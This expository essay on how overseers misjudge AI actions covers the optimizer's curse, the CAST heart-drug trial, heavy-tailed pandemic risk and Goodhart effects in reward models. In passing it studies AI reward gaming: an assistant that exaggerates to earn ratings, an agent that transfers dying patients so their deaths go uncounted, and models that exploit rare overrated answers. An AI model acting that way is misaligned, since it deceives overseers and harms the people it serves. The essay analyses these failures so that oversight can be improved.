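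Inflated scores can still mislead a developer about how much progress an agent has made. In Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

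A fresh judgment by the same overseer also corrects the inflation, provided that the error was random and not bias.

### When some actions are harder to judge

The curse leads to worse choices when some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose the overseer knows that a familiar action is worth 1 and also considers ten unfamiliar actions, each worth 0. The overseer's estimates of the unfamiliar actions have errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of them will look better than the familiar action 82% of the time, and the overseer will lose 1 by choosing it. No single estimate is biased, but the overseer favors actions that are hard to judge because only those can look much better than they are.

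The Bayesian correction is to shrink each estimate toward a prior, which is what the overseer would expect of an action of that kind before examining it. If the prior has mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the estimate J has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (J − μ)

when both follow bell curves. The fraction in brackets is close to 1 when the judgment is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. If the prior and the size of the errors are right, the corrected estimate of the chosen action is correct on average, however many actions the overseer compared.

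When all the actions share the same prior and are equally hard to judge, the correction shrinks every estimate by the same fraction, so the order stays the same. In the example with ten varying actions, the correction reduces the winner's average estimate from 2.18 to 1.09, which is its average true value.

The correction does change the choice between familiar and unfamiliar actions. Suppose the overseer's prior for unfamiliar actions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correction then halves their estimates, so the highest one typically falls from 1.54 to 0.77, and the overseer chooses the familiar action instead. An unfamiliar action now needs an original estimate above 2 to be chosen, which reduces the rate of wrong choices from 82% to 21%. The rate would fall to zero if the overseer knew that unfamiliar actions never differ in value, but then the overseer would have no reason to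 judge them.

Companies use similar corrections when they test many versions of a product and launch the apparent winners. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their method reduced the bias in estimates of the winners' effects at Meta more than existing methods did. In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage was more useful for measuring progress than for deciding which rewrites to accept. With 16 questions, it reduced the average overstatement of the best rewrites' advantage over their rivals from 5.0 points to 0.6 or less. But a Bayesian rule for accepting rewrites, with a prior from an earlier pilot run, did no better over whole runs than accepting any rewrite that scored higher.

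Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem of the dishonest shopping assistant. If the overseer halves every rating, the false claim about the television falls from 1 to 0.5 and the honest answer stays at 0, so the false claim still gets the higher rating, although its true value is −1. The formula assumes that errors average zero, but the assistant's exaggerations don't. An overseer who knew how much assistants usually exaggerate could subtract that amount, but an assistant still in training could respond by exaggerating more.

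## A heart-drug trial in which expert expectations had the wrong sign

An overseer's errors can all be in the same direction even when no agent exaggerates. In the 1980s, many cardiologists expected two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to save the lives of people recovering from a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the drugs on about 1,500 patients and found that they more than doubled the death rate.

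### Why doctors expected a benefit

After a heart attack, many people have an arrhythmia, or irregular heart rhythm, in which extra beats start too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with these extra beats had a fourfold higher death rate. Doctors had an explanation, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes from the philosopher Howick. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the resulting extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping blood. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very effectively, so doctors expected them to prevent fibrillation and save lives.

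The correlation was real, and the drugs did suppress the extra beats. But doctors also had to assume that these beats caused the deaths, although they could have been just a sign of a badly damaged heart. If that had been the only wrong assumption, the drugs would have been useless. Doctors also had to assume that the drugs had no other effect that could kill a patient, and a mistake about that could make the drugs deadly.

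There were warning signs. Earlier trials of drugs that suppress arrhythmias had mostly failed to reduce deaths, though the registry entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* notes that most were small and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in 95 patients. After six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on a placebo. Among the patients the researchers could still examine, 8% of the drug group had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% of the placebo group. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias, and added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

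Marketing may have made doctors more confident. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) reports that the official labeling of encainide and flecainide acknowledged that they could make heart rhythms worse, but that advertisements in medical journals played this down. By 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. Howick treats the case as a reason to trust statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that industry money had biased the experts, an argument that *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also discusses. If Holman is right, the manufacturers influenced doctors much as the shopping assistant influenced its customers.

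### What the trial found

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial. Every patient had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour with few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, on each patient, and excluded anyone whose rhythm got worse. A patient entered the main trial only if a drug suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. The trial then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, and neither the patient nor the doctor knew which.

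The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients and hoped to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. They chose a one-sided statistical test, which can show benefit but not harm. The independent data monitoring board added a threshold for harm, although its members did not expect to need it.

In September 1988, the board saw the first results, with the groups labeled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". Three of 576 patients in one group had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. The board decided not to find out which group was which, because the numbers were small and the trial was meant to study long-term use. The group with three deaths was the placebo group, though anyone who trusted the theory would have guessed it was taking the drugs. By April 1989 the difference had grown, and the board stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial when only 15% of the expected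 sudden deaths had occurred.

The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) describes these patients after an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final count, published in 1991, included late reports and a few more patients.

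| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

These totals include eight people whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, seven of them on the drugs. Excluding those eight, 56 patients died on the drugs and 25 on placebo.

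### The missing mechanism

Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, the pores that let sodium rush into a heart cell and make it fire. *Rate-dependent effects of lidocaine on cardiac dynamics* explains that blocking them makes stray beats less likely but also slows the electrical signal that spreads from cell to cell. Normally the signal crosses the heart and dies out, because the tissue behind it needs time to recover before it can fire again. If the signal is slow enough, it can loop back to tissue that has recovered and keep circling. This circling, called re-entry, can lead to fibrillation.

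Re-entry is more likely when part of the heart is short of blood, a condition called ischemia, because signals already travel slowly and unevenly there. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, note that more than three-quarters of the trial's patients entered it within 30 days of a heart attack, and that over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. In dog experiments described in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide provoked dangerous rhythms at therapeutic concentrations during acute ischemia. It took about 20 times as much to do so in dogs whose heart attacks had healed.

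The trial's data fit this explanation. According to *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, the drugs multiplied the risk by 8.7 after non-Q-wave heart attacks, which often leave living muscle short of blood, but only by 1.7 after the other main type. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contractions, which may explain some of the extra deaths from other heart problems.

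Doctors knew that the drugs could disturb the heart's rhythm, but they thought the risk was low in patients like these (Pratt and Moye, 1990, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*). The excess deaths continued throughout the trial, so excluding patients whose rhythms got worse at the start did not make the drugs safe. The doctors had not accounted for delayed, fatal re-entry.

Later researchers were able to include it. *A computational model to predict the effects of class I anti-arrhythmic drugs* (Moreno, Zhu and colleagues, 2011) presents a model that predicts the concentrations at which flecainide makes arrhythmias worse. *Computational Cardiology* notes that simulating a single cell can't explain why flecainide is more dangerous than lidocaine, another sodium-channel blocker, and that the difference appears only in simulations of a larger piece of heart tissue. So with a good enough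 model, someone could have foreseen the average harm without knowing which patients would die.

### One patient and fifteen hundred

Judging the drugs did not require predicting which patients would die. About 92% of the patients who took them had neither died nor had a cardiac arrest by the end of the trial. If a doctor had treated one patient and left a similar one untreated, the two would have fared the same 89% of the time, and the treated patient would have done better 3% of the time. Luck hid the harm in individual cases, but the doctors were wrong about the drugs' average effect.

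The investigators had assumed that 11% of patients would die suddenly over three years. At that rate, a 30% reduction would prevent about 9 sudden deaths per 1,000 patients in ten months. Instead, the drugs caused about 35 additional deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia per 1,000. An overseer who expected the 30% reduction would have overrated the drugs by about 44 per 1,000. This error was larger than the true difference of 35 and did not affect the estimate for leaving patients untreated, so the overseer would have wrongly ranked the drugs above no treatment.

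Pratt and Moye report that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 people who had taken encainide or flecainide, and the data gave no indication of the danger. One likely reason is that they had no suitable comparison. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, 8% to 15% of people who recover from a heart attack die in the following year. Patients taking the drugs in CAST died at a rate of about 9% a year, which would have looked normal without a placebo group, in which similar patients died at less than half that rate.

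It would have been even more misleading to compare patients whose extra beats were suppressed by the drugs with patients whose beats persisted. In data from CAST and its follow-up trial, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than the others. They seem to have been at lower risk to begin with, but a doctor could easily have credited the drugs.

With a proper control group, about 480 patients in each group would have been enough to detect the excess of deaths and arrests from arrhythmia, by Lehr's formula. Detecting a harm as small as the hoped-for benefit would have required a trial about as large as the one the investigators had planned. Even a large early difference can be partly due to which reports have arrived. After late reports came in, the sudden deaths in the September 1988 comparison rose from 3 to 10 in one group and from 19 to 22 in the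 other, and DeMets and Friedman note that the corrected figures would not have crossed the threshold for harm.

### Training an agent on the experts' approval

Suppose that in 1987 a developer had trained an AI agent to treat heart patients, using a panel of cardiologists' ratings of each decision before its outcome was known. The panel would probably have approved of prescribing encainide to patients with frequent extra heartbeats, and the agent would have learned to prescribe it. Adding more cardiologists would not have removed an error they shared, and shrinking the expected benefit toward zero would have left it positive.

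MONA would not have prevented this either. It rewards actions whose benefits the overseer can understand, and the cardiologists thought they understood the benefits of these drugs. The agent would have earned their approval without misleading anyone or tampering with anything.

An outcome-based reward could have led to the same mistake. If the developer had rewarded the agent for reducing extra beats on a heart monitor a week later, the feedback would have been quick and accurate, and the agent would have learned to prescribe the drugs. DeMets and Friedman warn against relying on such surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for the result that matters. A reward based on survival could have taught the agent to stop prescribing the drugs, but only after it had given them to hundreds of patients and left similar patients untreated for comparison.

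CAST is one of several trials in which the treatment turned out to be harmful. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, present nine such trials, eight of which stopped early. They selected these trials because they showed harm, so the number doesn't indicate how often experts are wrong.

### Correcting the overseer with past outcomes

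A developer could use past trial results to correct the overseer, then have the overseer judge the agent's new decisions in advance. This is an inference from how MONA works, and Farquhar and colleagues did not test it on a case like this. Their rules seem to permit it, since approval can draw on "entire research projects" as long as it does not use the actual outcome of the agent's action.

Let J be the overseer's estimate of a treatment's benefit compared with no treatment. For similar past cases, let J̄ be the average estimate and R̄ the average benefit that a trial measured. The corrected estimate is

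J + (R̄ − J̄)

For the heart drugs, J and J̄ are both 9 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, and R̄ is −35. The corrected estimate is therefore −35, with a standard error of about 10, and the overseer stops approving the drugs. The term in brackets removes bias as it does in the poker correction, but here it comes from other people's patients, so the agent's own luck doesn't affect its reward.

This keeps much of MONA's safety benefit, because the agent is not rewarded based on what happens to its own patients. An agent rewarded for its patients' survival might learn to transfer dying patients to another hospital so that their deaths would not count against it. The corrected overseer approves a transfer only if it expects the transfer to help the patient.

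The protection weakens if the agent's own records are later used to correct the overseer. Suppose the agent transfers some dying patients for an innocent reason. Its records omit their deaths, so its treatments look safer than they are. The corrected overseer then rates those treatments more highly, and further training makes the agent use them more. Trials that follow every patient independently of the agent are a safer source of corrections.

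The overseer may also have to act on results that nobody can explain. In 1991, the investigators did not know why the drugs had killed patients, but they had good reason to stop using them. A cautious developer could let unexplained bad results lower the overseer's ratings but require an explanation before good results raise them, because an unexplained success might be a hack. The agent would still miss some good strategies that nobody understood, such as Move 37.

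Past results can also mislead an overseer who applies them too broadly. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have done this with CAST by largely avoiding flecainide for more than three decades in patients with kinds of heart disease the trial did not study. Some recent studies have found no excess deaths among carefully selected patients with these conditions. Most of these studies were not randomized, however, and Karakasis and colleagues do not think they justify changing practice yet.

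### Harms that the correction misses

During the initial test period in CAST, every patient took an active drug, so the investigators could not tell whether the drugs were already killing people. When the board stopped two of the three drugs, the few results for the third, moricizine, were slightly favorable. The trial continued with moricizine alone, and the investigators added a placebo group to the two-week test period. During those two weeks, seventeen patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with three on placebo.

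Other harms appear too slowly for anyone to correct the overseer in time. The institute began a pilot study in 1982 and did not learn that the drugs were deadly until 1989, although they killed patients within months. If a treatment did its damage after twenty years, an agent could finish its training and treat a great many people before anyone corrected the overseer. A decision that happens once, such as the merger, may have no control group and no past cases similar enough to use.

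A trial can reveal a harm even if nobody has thought of its mechanism. The CAST investigators were counting deaths, so they did not have to foresee delayed re-entry. Counting would not work for consequences that no one can conceive of, because nobody would know what to count.

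## Pandemics, where rare extremes dominate the expected value

The heart-drug trial needed only about 1,500 patients to reveal an average harm, partly because no patient can add more than one death to the total. A single epidemic, by contrast, can kill a thousand people or a hundred million. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values, though rare, occur often enough to dominate its average or its variance. To estimate the expected value of a pandemic policy, an overseer has to estimate how often extreme epidemics occur and how large they get.

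### An average far out in the tail

Suppose a government can spend $8 billion on precautions at the start of each outbreak, which prevents all damage, or do nothing and bear the loss. The loss is at least $1 billion, and the probability that it exceeds x billion is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

This is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail, so very large losses are more common. If α is 1.1, half of all outbreaks cost less than $1.9 billion. The average is α/(α − 1), or $11 billion, and 93% of outbreaks cost less than that. The costliest 1%, which cost at least $66 billion each, account for about 66% of the average. The precautions are worth their price only because of these rare outbreaks.

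The average is so high because large losses become rarer only slightly faster than they grow. Outbreaks that cost between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute 2.3 to the average of 11. Those between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute 1.8, and each further tenfold step contributes 79% as much as the one before. If α were exactly 1, every step would contribute the same 2.3 and the sum would grow without limit. The mean is therefore infinite when α is 1 or less. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, so Lehr's formula, which needs a finite standard deviation, can't give the number of outbreaks a comparison would need.

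Small changes in α make a large difference to the average, in billions of dollars, and almost none to an ordinary outbreak.

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Share of the average from the costliest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 | 80% |

An overseer who believes α is 1.2 will reject the precautions, and one who believes it is 1.1 will buy them. Data from past outbreaks can't easily show which overseer is right. The best estimate of α from n outbreaks has a standard error of about α/√n, so 72 outbreaks leave an error of 0.13, which is larger than the 0.1 difference between the overseers' values.

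### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimates of the deaths from 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19 as of April 2020. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for 39% of all the deaths in their table. Together with the plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu, it accounts for 74%.

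They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62, which would make the mean infinite. But no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and a quantity with an upper limit always has a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before fitting the tail. If H is the world's population, 7.7 billion, and L is the smallest death toll that counts, a toll of Y becomes

L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

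This transformation hardly changes any recorded toll (the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 138.7 million), but it moves the upper limit from 7.7 billion to infinity, so that a power law can apply. They fitted the tail to the transformed data above 200,000 deaths, then converted back to get what they call the shadow mean. For epidemics above that threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all epidemics, the average rises from 4.9 million to 7 million.

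Cirillo and Taleb checked whether bad historical data could explain the heavy tail. They varied every death toll at random by up to 20%, and separately deleted up to seven epidemics, 10,000 times each. The tail exponent α stayed below 1. A larger uncertainty comes from having so few big epidemics. They estimate ξ = 1/α at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. If their other fitted values stay the same, their formula gives a shadow mean of about 5 million when ξ is one standard error lower and about 51 million when it is one standard error higher.

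The shape of the tail is also open to dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics well. Its tail is heavy, but all its moments are finite. When Corral fitted a power law, the exponent kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, as it would if the data were log-normal. The power law fit as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

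But a finite mean can still be hard to estimate. Corral's fitted curve has a mean of about 25 million deaths, more than half of which comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping each of those epidemics at 7.7 billion deaths lowers the mean to about 14 million. So the same 72 epidemics give an average of 4.9 million, 7 million or 14 million, depending on how the overseer treats events that have never happened.

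Cirillo and Taleb's table listed COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths, a figure that soon went out of date. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate that the pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which would make it the sixth-largest epidemic in the table.

### Forecasts, probabilities and sizes

The pandemic also started an argument about whether anyone should forecast such events. The *International Journal of Forecasting* invited Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis to set out their views and criticize each other's (International Institute of Forecasters, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis*, 2020).

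*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) compared predictions with results. New York's governor had warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but 18,569 patients were in hospital when demand for intensive care began to fall. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Eight models' forecasts of American deaths in a single week, made about three weeks ahead, ranged from 2,419 to 11,190. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* later supported this criticism of forecasting, finding that about two-thirds of the models it examined did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

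Their second argument is that precautions can also do harm. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that an immediate lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths were possible, but say that governments should have reconsidered as better data arrived. They cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025. They argue that a planner who considers the worst case for the disease should also consider the worst case for the response.

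Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, reply that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong, because a single number describes a heavy-tailed quantity poorly even when it turns out to be right. They add that a forecast can't be scored in the usual way if people act on it. The forecast that New York would need 140,000 beds was a warning about what might happen without a response, and the state did respond.

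Their explanation of why the tail is heavy shows what makes the average so hard to judge. An epidemic multiplies, so its size is roughly X = e^r, where r is its total growth. Suppose r follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ, which has a fairly light tail. Then

P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent λ. In the government's example, exponents of 1.2 and 1.05 correspond to an average growth r of 0.83 and 0.95. An overseer who misjudges average growth by 14% can therefore misjudge the average loss by a factor of 3.5.

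The same equation gives some support to Ioannidis and colleagues, because if scientists learn enough about a virus to confine r to a narrow range, they also confine X. Taleb and colleagues answer that the tail stays heavy even as knowledge improves, because viruses mutate and people who stop worrying about a disease let it spread. New data should therefore reassure an overseer only to the extent that they narrow the range of possible future growth, and early in an outbreak they usually don't narrow it much.

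The two sides also disagree about the 72 epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues see "astounding selection bias", because thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths are probably missing from the historical record. Taleb and colleagues respond that they study extremes on purpose, and that random sets of 30 epidemics from the list still give exponents below 1. Random subsets can't show what is missing from the whole list, but missing small outbreaks would barely change the total number of deaths, which is what a government needs if it wants to know how many people epidemics kill in a century. Adding 3,000 outbreaks with 2,000 deaths each would lower the average per outbreak from 4.9 million to about 116,000 but raise the total by only 2%.

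Taleb and colleagues had also dismissed superforecasting, a research program that finds and trains unusually accurate forecasters, as a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answer that it was not designed to estimate the risk of extreme events. American intelligence agencies sponsored forecasting tournaments on questions that would soon be settled and whose answers had a probability between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that their methods may help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

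Tetlock and colleagues counter that precaution needs probabilities too. A government can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, so it has to decide which ones are likely enough to justify the cost. Better forecasters make precaution less wasteful. In an illustration based on the team's earlier data, when both groups catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters raise a false alarm in 50% of the cases where there is no threat, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. The team also asks what a prudent president would have done in 2019 if the estimated probability of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%.

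Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reply that the probability of passing a threshold is very different from the expected loss beyond it. If K is the threshold, the expected loss from events above it is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx

where the integral runs from K to infinity. The first term is what an overseer gets by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the size of the smallest loss that counts as one. The second covers everything worse. For a Pareto distribution, the second term is 1/(α − 1) times the first, so at an exponent of 1.1 it is ten times as large.

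For example, a loss above $100 billion has a probability of 0.63% in the government's case. A forecaster who knows this probability exactly but treats every such loss as $100 billion will estimate the expected cost of these disasters at $0.63 billion per outbreak instead of $6.9 billion. At the exponent Cirillo and Taleb estimated, a forecaster who gets a probability wrong by a factor of two will also get the size of the event with that probability wrong by a factor of three.

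If the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so the president's estimate would rise tenfold. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that skill at forecasting the probability provides no information about the expected loss. A rational precaution needs a probability, as Tetlock and colleagues argue. It also needs the size of the losses beyond the threshold, as the rejoinder argues, and tournaments on yes-or-no questions don't measure that.

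### Realized outcomes do no better

Rewarding the government's advisers for how their policies turn out avoids the difficulty of judging expected losses, but it usually gives the better reward to an agent that advises doing nothing. In 90% of outbreaks, doing nothing costs less than the $8 billion for precautions.

Averaging over more outbreaks improves the estimate very slowly. In a typical set of 100 outbreaks, the average loss is only about $5 billion, less than half the true average of $11 billion, because the set contains no outbreak large enough to raise it. In a typical set of 10,000, the average is about $7 billion, so the reckless policy would still look cheaper more often than not. When outcomes have finite variance, four times as much data halves the error of an average. When α is 1.1, the error for n outbreaks shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2¹¹, or 2,048,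 times as much data.

Taleb (2020) gives an even more extreme figure in *On single point forecasts for fat tailed variables*. A sample average from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.13 needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

In the earlier model, R = Q(a) + e, the luck term e still averages zero as long as the mean is finite. But under the reckless policy, e is slightly favorable almost every time and disastrous on rare occasions. Training that ends before a disaster teaches the agent that precautions are a waste of money. If a disaster occurs during training, that single result may make the agent far too cautious.

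Control groups, which exposed the danger of the heart drugs, are also of limited use here. Comparing many small outbreaks with and without precautions can show how much the precautions reduce ordinary losses, but it provides little evidence about the few outbreaks that account for most of the average loss. An overseer can at least consider evidence beyond these outcomes, such as how fast a virus spreads, how many people it could reach and how large epidemics have been elsewhere.

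### Infinite and undefined expectations

Some gambles have no finite expected value for an overseer to estimate. The oldest example is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Each n has probability 1/2ⁿ, so it adds $1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible values of n, so the sum is infinite, even though half of all games pay only $2.

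The usual reply is that no bank could pay. If the bank has about $1 billion (2³⁰ dollars), the game's expected value is only $31. Another reply, from Daniel Bernoulli in the 18th century, is that an extra dollar means less to a richer player. This solves the original game, but larger prizes make the game's expected value to the player infinite again unless there is a limit to how good any prize can be.

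The Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, is worse. The player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if the first heads comes on an odd toss and loses that amount if it comes on an even one. The contributions to the expected value are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

In this order the sum is ln 2, or about 0.69. Rearranged, the same terms can add up to any number, and nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the expected value is undefined.

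Kenny Easwaran replied that a player's average winnings over many games still tend toward ln 2, in the sense that a large deviation becomes less and less likely, so ln 2 is a reasonable price for someone who will play very often. Mark Colyvan proposed comparing options outcome by outcome. A version of the game that always pays $1 more is clearly better than the original, even though neither has an expected value. The method works for any two gambles whose difference has an expected value, even if neither gamble has one by itself.

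In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman applied the problem to climate policy in what he called the dismal theorem. Limited data can't rule out extreme warming, so the distribution of possible damage has a heavy tail. Weitzman also assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. An overseer who accepts both assumptions should be willing to pay almost any amount today to ensure that some consumption remains in the future.

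William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, who debated the theorem with Weitzman in a 2011 symposium, objected that the infinity comes from the second assumption. If even the end of civilization is only finitely bad, the amount worth paying to prevent it is finite too. Choosing that finite value is then a large part of the decision. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite the theorem as a reason not to weigh costs against benefits when survival is at stake. Their argument works only if the precaution has no catastrophic tail, and Ioannidis and colleagues dispute that long lockdowns meet this condition.

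### Heavy tails in the reward itself

So far the heavy tail has been in the consequences, but it can also be in the overseer's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when an agent optimizes a reward U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

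Developers who train chatbots with human feedback usually add a penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, whose answers the reward was built to judge. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, a trained model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the answers may be no better than before.

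A trained model can greatly raise its average error while staying close to the original model if it very rarely produces extremely overrated answers. Suppose the errors follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1. About 4 in 100,000 of the original model's answers then have an error above 10,000. A trained model that gives such answers once in every 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average error from 11 to about 117. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.002. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of this size could raise the average error by at most 0.07.

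Light-tailed errors are much safer. Kwa and colleagues proved that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that would earn unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13, with almost no gain in average reward.

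Yet researchers had already seen chatbots get worse as they were trained harder on a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward's errors in those cases depended on an answer's true value. In their example, the overseer judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes random errors about mediocre ones. Only mediocre answers can then get extremely high scores, so an agent that searches for such scores ends up with mediocre answers. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and it can happen without heavy-tailed errors.

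In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that heavy tails can make optimization harmful, not just useless. When the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, the two can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so that selecting more strictly makes the result worse. They estimate that even if a measure has a 0.99 correlation with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 14% of options can be counterproductive.

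It may help to replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy much more heavily for making a rare answer many times more common. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this penalty limits how far the average reward can rise, for a class of heavy tails that are lighter than any power law.

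Zhang and colleagues then trained a small language model on a reward whose extremes they had exaggerated by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Under the KL penalty, the answers' scores from a stronger reward model rose at first, then fell sharply with more training. Under the Rényi penalty, those scores usually rose and leveled off. The researchers had to create the heavy tails themselves because common reward models still seem to have light ones on ordinary questions.

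The simplest remedy that Kwa and colleagues mention is to cap the reward, but this works badly when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent that ignores huge gains and losses because they don't affect its reward. The government's adviser would have the same problem. If its reward counted losses only up to $100 billion, doing nothing would appear to cost an average of $4.7 billion instead of $11 billion, and the adviser would learn to skip the precautions.

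### When heavy tails do no harm

A limit on the losses themselves is different, because if an outbreak really can't cost more than $100 billion, $4.7 billion is the right average and skipping the precautions is the right choice. The overseer's estimate of the tail also matters much less with the limit, as these average losses in billions of dollars show.

| Tail exponent | No limit | Limit of $100 trillion | Limit of $100 billion |
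|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 9.8 | 5.1 |

With the lower limit, doing nothing costs less than $8 billion on average for every exponent in the table. A limit of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, keeps the average finite, but the decision still depends on the exponent. The world's population similarly limits the deaths in an epidemic, which rules out an infinite average. But that limit is about 100,000 times the median death toll, so it makes the average barely easier to estimate.

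Heavy tails are also harmless when every option shares them, because shared errors cancel. If a government is choosing between two warehouses for medical supplies, and the choice doesn't affect how bad the next pandemic will be, an overseer can misjudge the pandemic's cost and still rank the warehouses correctly. But if one region tries the first warehouse in a mild year and another tries the second in a terrible one, the difference in severity distorts the comparison of realized outcomes. Those outcomes have to be compared within the same pandemic, much as Sakib gave every attempt in a group the same luck.

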